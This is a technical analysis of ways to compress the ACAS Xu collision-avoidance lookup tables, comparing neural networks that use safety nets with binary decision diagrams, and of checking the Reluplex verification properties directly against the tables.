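Checking equality doesn't require a formal verifier if the inputs are rounded. One run through every grid point would take about half an hour at the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured on a desktop processor, 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS. Reluplex and its successors are needed only if the network will accept unrounded measurements.

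Christensen and colleagues argue that such a sweep helps to meet eleven of the objectives in EASA's Issue 2. Their argument is strongest for the requirement to set a limit on errors with new inputs. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks, but here there are no new inputs, so the limit is zero. This persuasively answers a requirement that EASA wrote with more open-ended tasks in mind.

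A sweep is a weaker match for two of EASA's other demands. EASA asks for evidence that a network is stable when its input changes slightly, but a sweep shows only that the hybrid is as stable as the table, which can switch advisories when a measurement moves by a foot. EASA also asks for tests of the network in its final software. A sweep on a workstation meets that demand only if the aircraft's computer rounds its arithmetic exactly as the workstation does. If it doesn't, the aircraft's computer could select a different advisory than the workstation did when two are almost tied, as in the attacks by Jia and Rinard. The obvious remedy is to repeat the sweep on the aircraft's own hardware, which is slower but requires no new theory.

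### How much memory the hybrid saves

The German study gives these sizes for the finished systems, in units of about a million bytes (MiB).

| | Networks | Safety net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 3.22 | 1.54 | 4.76 |
| VCAS | 1.44 | 221.40 | 222.83 |

The VCAS networks are wrong at about 2% of grid points, or about 814,000 entries. The researchers store each entry in about 280 bytes and estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB.

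Christensen and colleagues compare both totals with the 4 GiB they give for ACAS X and report an almost thousandfold reduction for HCAS. But HCAS never had a 4 GiB table; its grid has 2.2 million points, and the safety net returns only one of five advisories at each. A plain list with one byte per point would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid, and would need no coordinates because an entry's position identifies the state. For VCAS the list would be 35 MiB, or 17 MiB with two advisories per byte, which is smaller than even the compact version of the hybrid.

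The study shows that the method works, but for these two systems a list is smaller and needs no network. A full-size table might favour the hybrid. The researchers estimate that ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion states for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. The tables that Boniol and colleagues describe as certified are much coarser, with about 9 million states for each combination of τ and previous advisory, or 449 million in total. Packed at three bits each, their advisories alone would fill about 168 MB.

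Suppose the safety net stores each entry as five four-byte coordinates and a one-byte advisory. If networks matched those tables at 99.65% of points, as in HCAS, the safety net would need about 33 MB, and the hybrid would be far smaller than the list. If they matched at 95.4%, as the French team's networks did on the ACAS Xu tables, the safety net would need about 430 MB, more than twice as much as the list.

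## Compressing the tables exactly with binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues, from the French research institutes ISAE-SUPAERO and ONERA, used binary decision diagrams (BDDs) to compress the advisories in the five tables they describe as certified. A plain list of these advisories would take up about 168 MB, while the BDDs store them unchanged in 11.9 MB. Hardware designers have used BDDs for decades, and building one requires no training or approximation. But these BDDs hold only the winning advisory for each state, and ACAS Xu also needs the scores when it deals with several intruders.

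### How a diagram shares its parts

Suppose a system should turn if the intruder is at the same height (y) and is either near (x) or approaching fast (z). A decision tree that tests x, then y, then z has seven tests, one for x, two for y and four for z.

Many of these questions are redundant. A BDD drops a question if both answers lead to the same place, and merges two questions if their continuations are identical. Here, the outcome depends only on y if x is true, and on y and then z if x is false, which leaves four questions. Asking about y first leaves only three, because the outcome is already known if y is false.

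The size of a BDD depends on the order in which it tests its variables. Once that order is fixed, each function has exactly one fully reduced diagram. This makes it straightforward to test whether two functions are equal, according to Bryant (1992) in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*.

### Turning a table entry into bits

A BDD's variables can only be true or false, so the team numbered the grid values of each table variable and wrote the numbers in binary. The 41 distances take six bits, the 39 values of each angle take six, and the two speeds and τ take four each. A state therefore takes 30 bits. Each of the five previous advisories has its own diagram.

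Ordinary binary numbers work poorly here because neighbouring values can have very different bits. Going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) changes all three. If a turn were the advisory only at positions 3 and 4, a diagram would need five questions to identify them. The team used Gray code, in which neighbouring numbers differ by a single bit. In Gray code, 3 is 010 and 4 is 110, so the turn applies whenever the last two bits are 1 and 0, and the diagram needs only two questions. Advisories mostly cover connected regions of the table, so Gray code should often make the diagrams smaller, but the team does not report how large they would have been in ordinary binary.

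For the table that applies after a strong right turn, the paper reports that a standard BDD library cut the diagram from 902,180 questions to 483,638 by reordering them. The new order starts with the leading bits of the distance, the angles and the speeds, which divide the encounters into broad regions, and puts the bits of τ near the end.

Boniol and colleagues infer that τ has little influence on the advisory, and that splitting the prototype networks by τ may not have been the best choice. The variable order alone does not show that τ has little influence. In the example above, asking about x, then z, then y also gives a diagram with three questions, even though y comes last and has the most influence. Changing y changes the outcome for three of the four combinations of x and z, while changing x changes it for only one of the four combinations of y and z.

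For each table, the team built one diagram per advisory and checked that exactly one of the five returns true for any state. The fifth advisory must therefore apply whenever the other four don't, so the team dropped the largest diagram and combined the rest. It translated the results for all five tables into about 1.5 million lines of C, then ran the code on every state in the tables. The code's advisory matched the table's each time, which shows that the compression is exact without relying on the BDD library or the translation being correct.

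### Smaller than the tables, but without the scores

The diagrams take up between 1.8 and 2.8 MB each, compared with 944 MB for each table.

| | Total size | Advisories | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tables | 4,720 MB | Exact | Exact |
| Packed list of advisories | 168 MB | Exact | None |
| Binary decision diagrams | 11.9 MB | Exact | None |
| 45 prototype networks | 2.4 MB | Approximate | Approximate |

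The diagrams are about 400 times smaller than the tables. Dropping the scores and packing the advisories tightly accounts for a factor of 28, and the diagrams account for the remaining factor of 14. Boniol and colleagues also compare their result with a network backed by a safety net. They cite at least 65 MB per table for that design, but its published sizes vary too widely to rank the two reliably.

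At 11.9 MB, the diagrams would fit easily into the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues thought older avionics could hold. Storing the advisories alone therefore did not require a neural network. BDDs were already well established when the network project began, but its aim was to keep the scores too.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams cannot directly handle several intruders. Losing the scores is also a problem with a single intruder, because ACAS Xu weighs several possible positions for it and applies online costs before choosing an advisory. The diagrams could replace the tables only in a simpler system that uses a single estimate of the intruder's position and issues the table's advisory unaltered. They would also fail any part of the standard's conformance test that compares scores.

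Boniol and colleagues estimate that encoding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. A BDD saves space where parts of a table are identical, and neighbouring states are far more likely to share an advisory than all their scores. Origami compression, similarly, saved much space only by treating slightly different scores as equal. The team suggests handling the large clear-of-conflict regions separately to make room for the scores, but has not tried it, so it remains open whether an exact method could fit the scores into 120 MB.

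### How fast are the diagrams?

The team timed ten million random lookups with strong right as the previous advisory. The table was too large for the four small computer boards, so only the networks and the diagrams ran on them. Times are in microseconds.

| Computer | Network, average | Diagram, average | Network, longest | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 1.6 | 0.45 | 3,010 | 2,640 |
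| BeagleBone Green | 514 | 7.4 | 16,358 | 5,786 |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 | 2.9 | 5,267 | 1,064 |
| RISC-V board | 279 | 5.4 | 4,574 | 404 |
| Kria KR260 | 199 | 3.1 | 1,400 | 188 |

On the boards, the diagrams were 25 to 70 times as fast as the networks on average. Part of that gap may come from the software that ran the networks, because moving from the desktop to the boards slowed the networks by a factor of 45 to 325 but the diagrams by only 6 to 16. Some of the network timings also look wrong. The shortest desktop timing is 0.009 microseconds. One run of a network takes 13,000 multiplications, so the desktop processor would have had to do 1.4 trillion multiplications a second.

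Lookups in the original table averaged 123 microseconds on the desktop. Fetching a number from memory usually takes about a thousandth of that, so the program may have been reading from disk. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a diagram is faster than a table held in memory.

For a safety system, the longest lookup time matters more than the average. On an ordinary processor, that time can depend on what else the computer is doing. The team also put the diagram on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits can be configured for a single task. Every lookup on the FPGA took between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds, which is the study's best evidence for predictable timing. The diagram used more than 70% of the chip's roughly 4 MB of internal memory, so all five diagrams would need about three times as much memory as the chip has.

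Speed probably doesn't matter when choosing between the two methods. ACAS Xu needs at most hundreds of evaluations a second, and even the slowest board in the table could run a network almost 2,000 times a second.

### Do the prototype networks match these tables?

Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the 45 prototype networks, the first for each previous advisory. They ran each network on states from the corresponding table and counted how often its advisory matched the table's.

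| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table says clear of conflict | Agreement where the table says turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

They treat the low figures in the last column as a systematic weakness of compression by neural network, but that does not follow, because the networks were trained on the prototype table and not on these five. The prototype table had 120 million states, and its networks cover nine values of τ. The five tables have about 449 million states in total, and each covers ten values of τ. For each combination of τ and previous advisory, the prototype table had about 2.7 million states and the newer tables have 9 million, so at least 70% of the newer tables' states in each combination cannot have been in the training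 data.

The dates also suggest different versions of the tables. The networks were public by 2017. Boniol and colleagues cite a copy of the standard licensed to ONERA, so their tables probably come from that standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (December 2020). The developers had more than three years to change the costs, the aircraft model and the grid, and they had already revised the scores once during the network project.

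The figures in the last column therefore combine errors from compression with differences between the two versions of the logic. The single large network that Julian and colleagues trained kept 90–94% of the turns in its table. If the prototype networks copied their own table equally well, compression would account for 6 to 10 percentage points of disagreement, and the other 20 or more would have a different cause. But the prototype networks are smaller and may have copied their table less accurately.

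Two details of the test could also have affected the result. All five networks are for a τ of zero, and Boniol and colleagues do not say whether they left out the table's states with other values of τ. If they included those states, they tested the networks on encounters that other networks were supposed to handle. The test also counts a weak right turn in place of a strong one as a full error, just like a turn in the wrong direction.

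Someone with both tables could measure the version difference by comparing them at the grid points they share. Boniol and colleagues could also train new networks of the same shape on their own tables. Any disagreement on turns between those networks and the tables would then come from compression.

Part of their conclusion holds regardless of the cause. The large network from 2018 was also less accurate on turns than overall, so an average does hide a network's weakest behaviour. Networks that disagree with the tables in 30–43% of the states that call for a turn cannot stand in for them, so a proof about the prototype networks does not apply to the standard.

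### Checking the ten properties on the tables

To check a property, the team built a BDD of the states the property covers and intersected it with the BDD of the states where the system issues a forbidden advisory. If the intersection is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, every state in the intersection is a counterexample.

Property 8 applies only after a weak left turn, so the team checked it on one table. They checked the other nine properties on all five tables. Of these 46 checks, 36 succeeded and ten failed, and the failures involved four properties.

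| Property | Previous advisories that Reluplex covered | Reluplex's result on the networks | Previous advisories for which the tables fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | Holds on 41, timeout on 4 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 2 | All except clear of conflict | Violated on 35 of 36 | Clear of conflict, strong left, strong right |
| 5 | Clear of conflict | Holds | Weak right, strong right |
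| 7 | Clear of conflict | Timeout | Weak left, weak right |

Boniol and colleagues write that several properties that Reluplex had verified on networks do not hold on the tables. The conflict is much smaller when the comparison is limited to the cases Reluplex originally examined, and only property 1 remains as a possible contradiction. Property 5 holds on the table when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", the only case that Katz and colleagues examined. Property 7 was never verified, and it holds on the table in the one case where Reluplex tried it. Property 2 had already failed on nearly all the networks.

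Properties 1 and 2, however, cannot have kept their original meaning, because both concern scores and the diagrams contain none. Property 1 caps the score for clear of conflict at 1,500, and property 2 requires only that this score not be the worst. The study does not give the new wording, but both properties most likely became "the system advises clear of conflict", since they cover the same encounters and have identical results on all five tables. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, similarly paraphrases one of Reluplex's properties as a rule not to alert when the intruder is distant and much slower.

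That rule is stricter than either original. Hypothetically, clear of conflict could score 900, a weak left turn 850, and every other advisory more than 900. Property 1 would hold because clear of conflict scores below 1,500, and property 2 would hold because it doesn't have the highest score. But the system would choose the weak left turn, which has the lowest score. The tables can therefore fail the stricter rule without contradicting anything that Reluplex proved.

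Turning may also be reasonable in these encounters. The ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s or more, so from 55,948 ft it would reach a slow intruder straight ahead in 44 to 52 seconds. ACAS Xu also has to keep aircraft well clear of each other, which can justify an early turn. When the previous advisory was a strong turn, the tables may favour continuing it, as Katz and colleagues found with the networks. That would not explain the failure when the previous advisory was clear of conflict.

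The failures of property 5 matter little for safety if the aircraft are at the same height, because the intruder is already within near mid-air collision distance. Boniol and colleagues do not list their counterexamples, so it is unclear what the tables advise instead of a strong right turn, or at what τ. For property 7, they must have limited the check to large values of τ, because otherwise the three tables that satisfy it would never advise a strong turn.

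Property 8 gives the clearest comparison. It fails on one network, and Katz and colleagues attributed the failure to a disagreement between that network and their lookup table. The property holds on the newer table, which fits their explanation, although they used a different version of the table.

### What a successful check covers

A BDD check covers every grid point inside the property's region, but a measurement inside the region can round to a grid point outside it. Suppose, using made-up grid points, that the table has entries at 1,500 and 2,000 ft. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 ft, so the check would include only the entry for 1,500. A measurement of 1,790 ft would round to 2,000, and the system would use an entry that the check had skipped. Extending each region to include every grid point that its measurements can round to would fix this. A narrow region might also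 contain no grid points, in which case the property would hold automatically. The study does not report how many states each check covered.

Measurements by Boniol and colleagues suggest that verifying properties directly on the tables is feasible, although they call it computationally prohibitive. Even at the slow average of 123 microseconds per lookup, a program could go through all 90 million states of one table in about three hours. The advantage of the diagrams is convenience, since an engineer can use them to answer new questions without scanning the tables again. Boniol's list of publications includes a second preprint on this use, *Symbolic Verification of ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables using Binary Decision Diagrams*.

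To illustrate that convenience, the team added an eleventh property, which says that the system advises clear of conflict if the intruder is behind the ownship, heading the same way and no faster. The property holds on all five tables. Reluplex can also express the speed comparison, because it is a linear inequality and Reluplex accepts any set of linear constraints on the inputs, although the team says that verifiers for neural networks typically do not support such comparisons. BDDs would have a real advantage with nonlinear relationships, such as a limit on the distance at closest approach.

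### Were the properties ever requirements?

Given these failures, Boniol and colleagues ask whether the tables or the properties should be treated as the correct description of ACAS Xu. In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote that it was "desirable" to verify their properties, and when property 2 failed, they accepted the networks' behaviour instead of treating it as a fault. Their paper does not derive the ten properties from an official specification, and the standard did not yet exist.

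Manufacturers have to follow the algorithm and tables prescribed by the published standard, even where an entry violates a property. The properties can still help engineers find entries to re-examine, but someone with knowledge of air traffic then has to decide whether the entry or the property is wrong. A manufacturer cannot make that decision alone, because if it changed its equipment to satisfy property 5 after a right turn, the equipment would no longer match the prescribed tables and could fail the conformance test.
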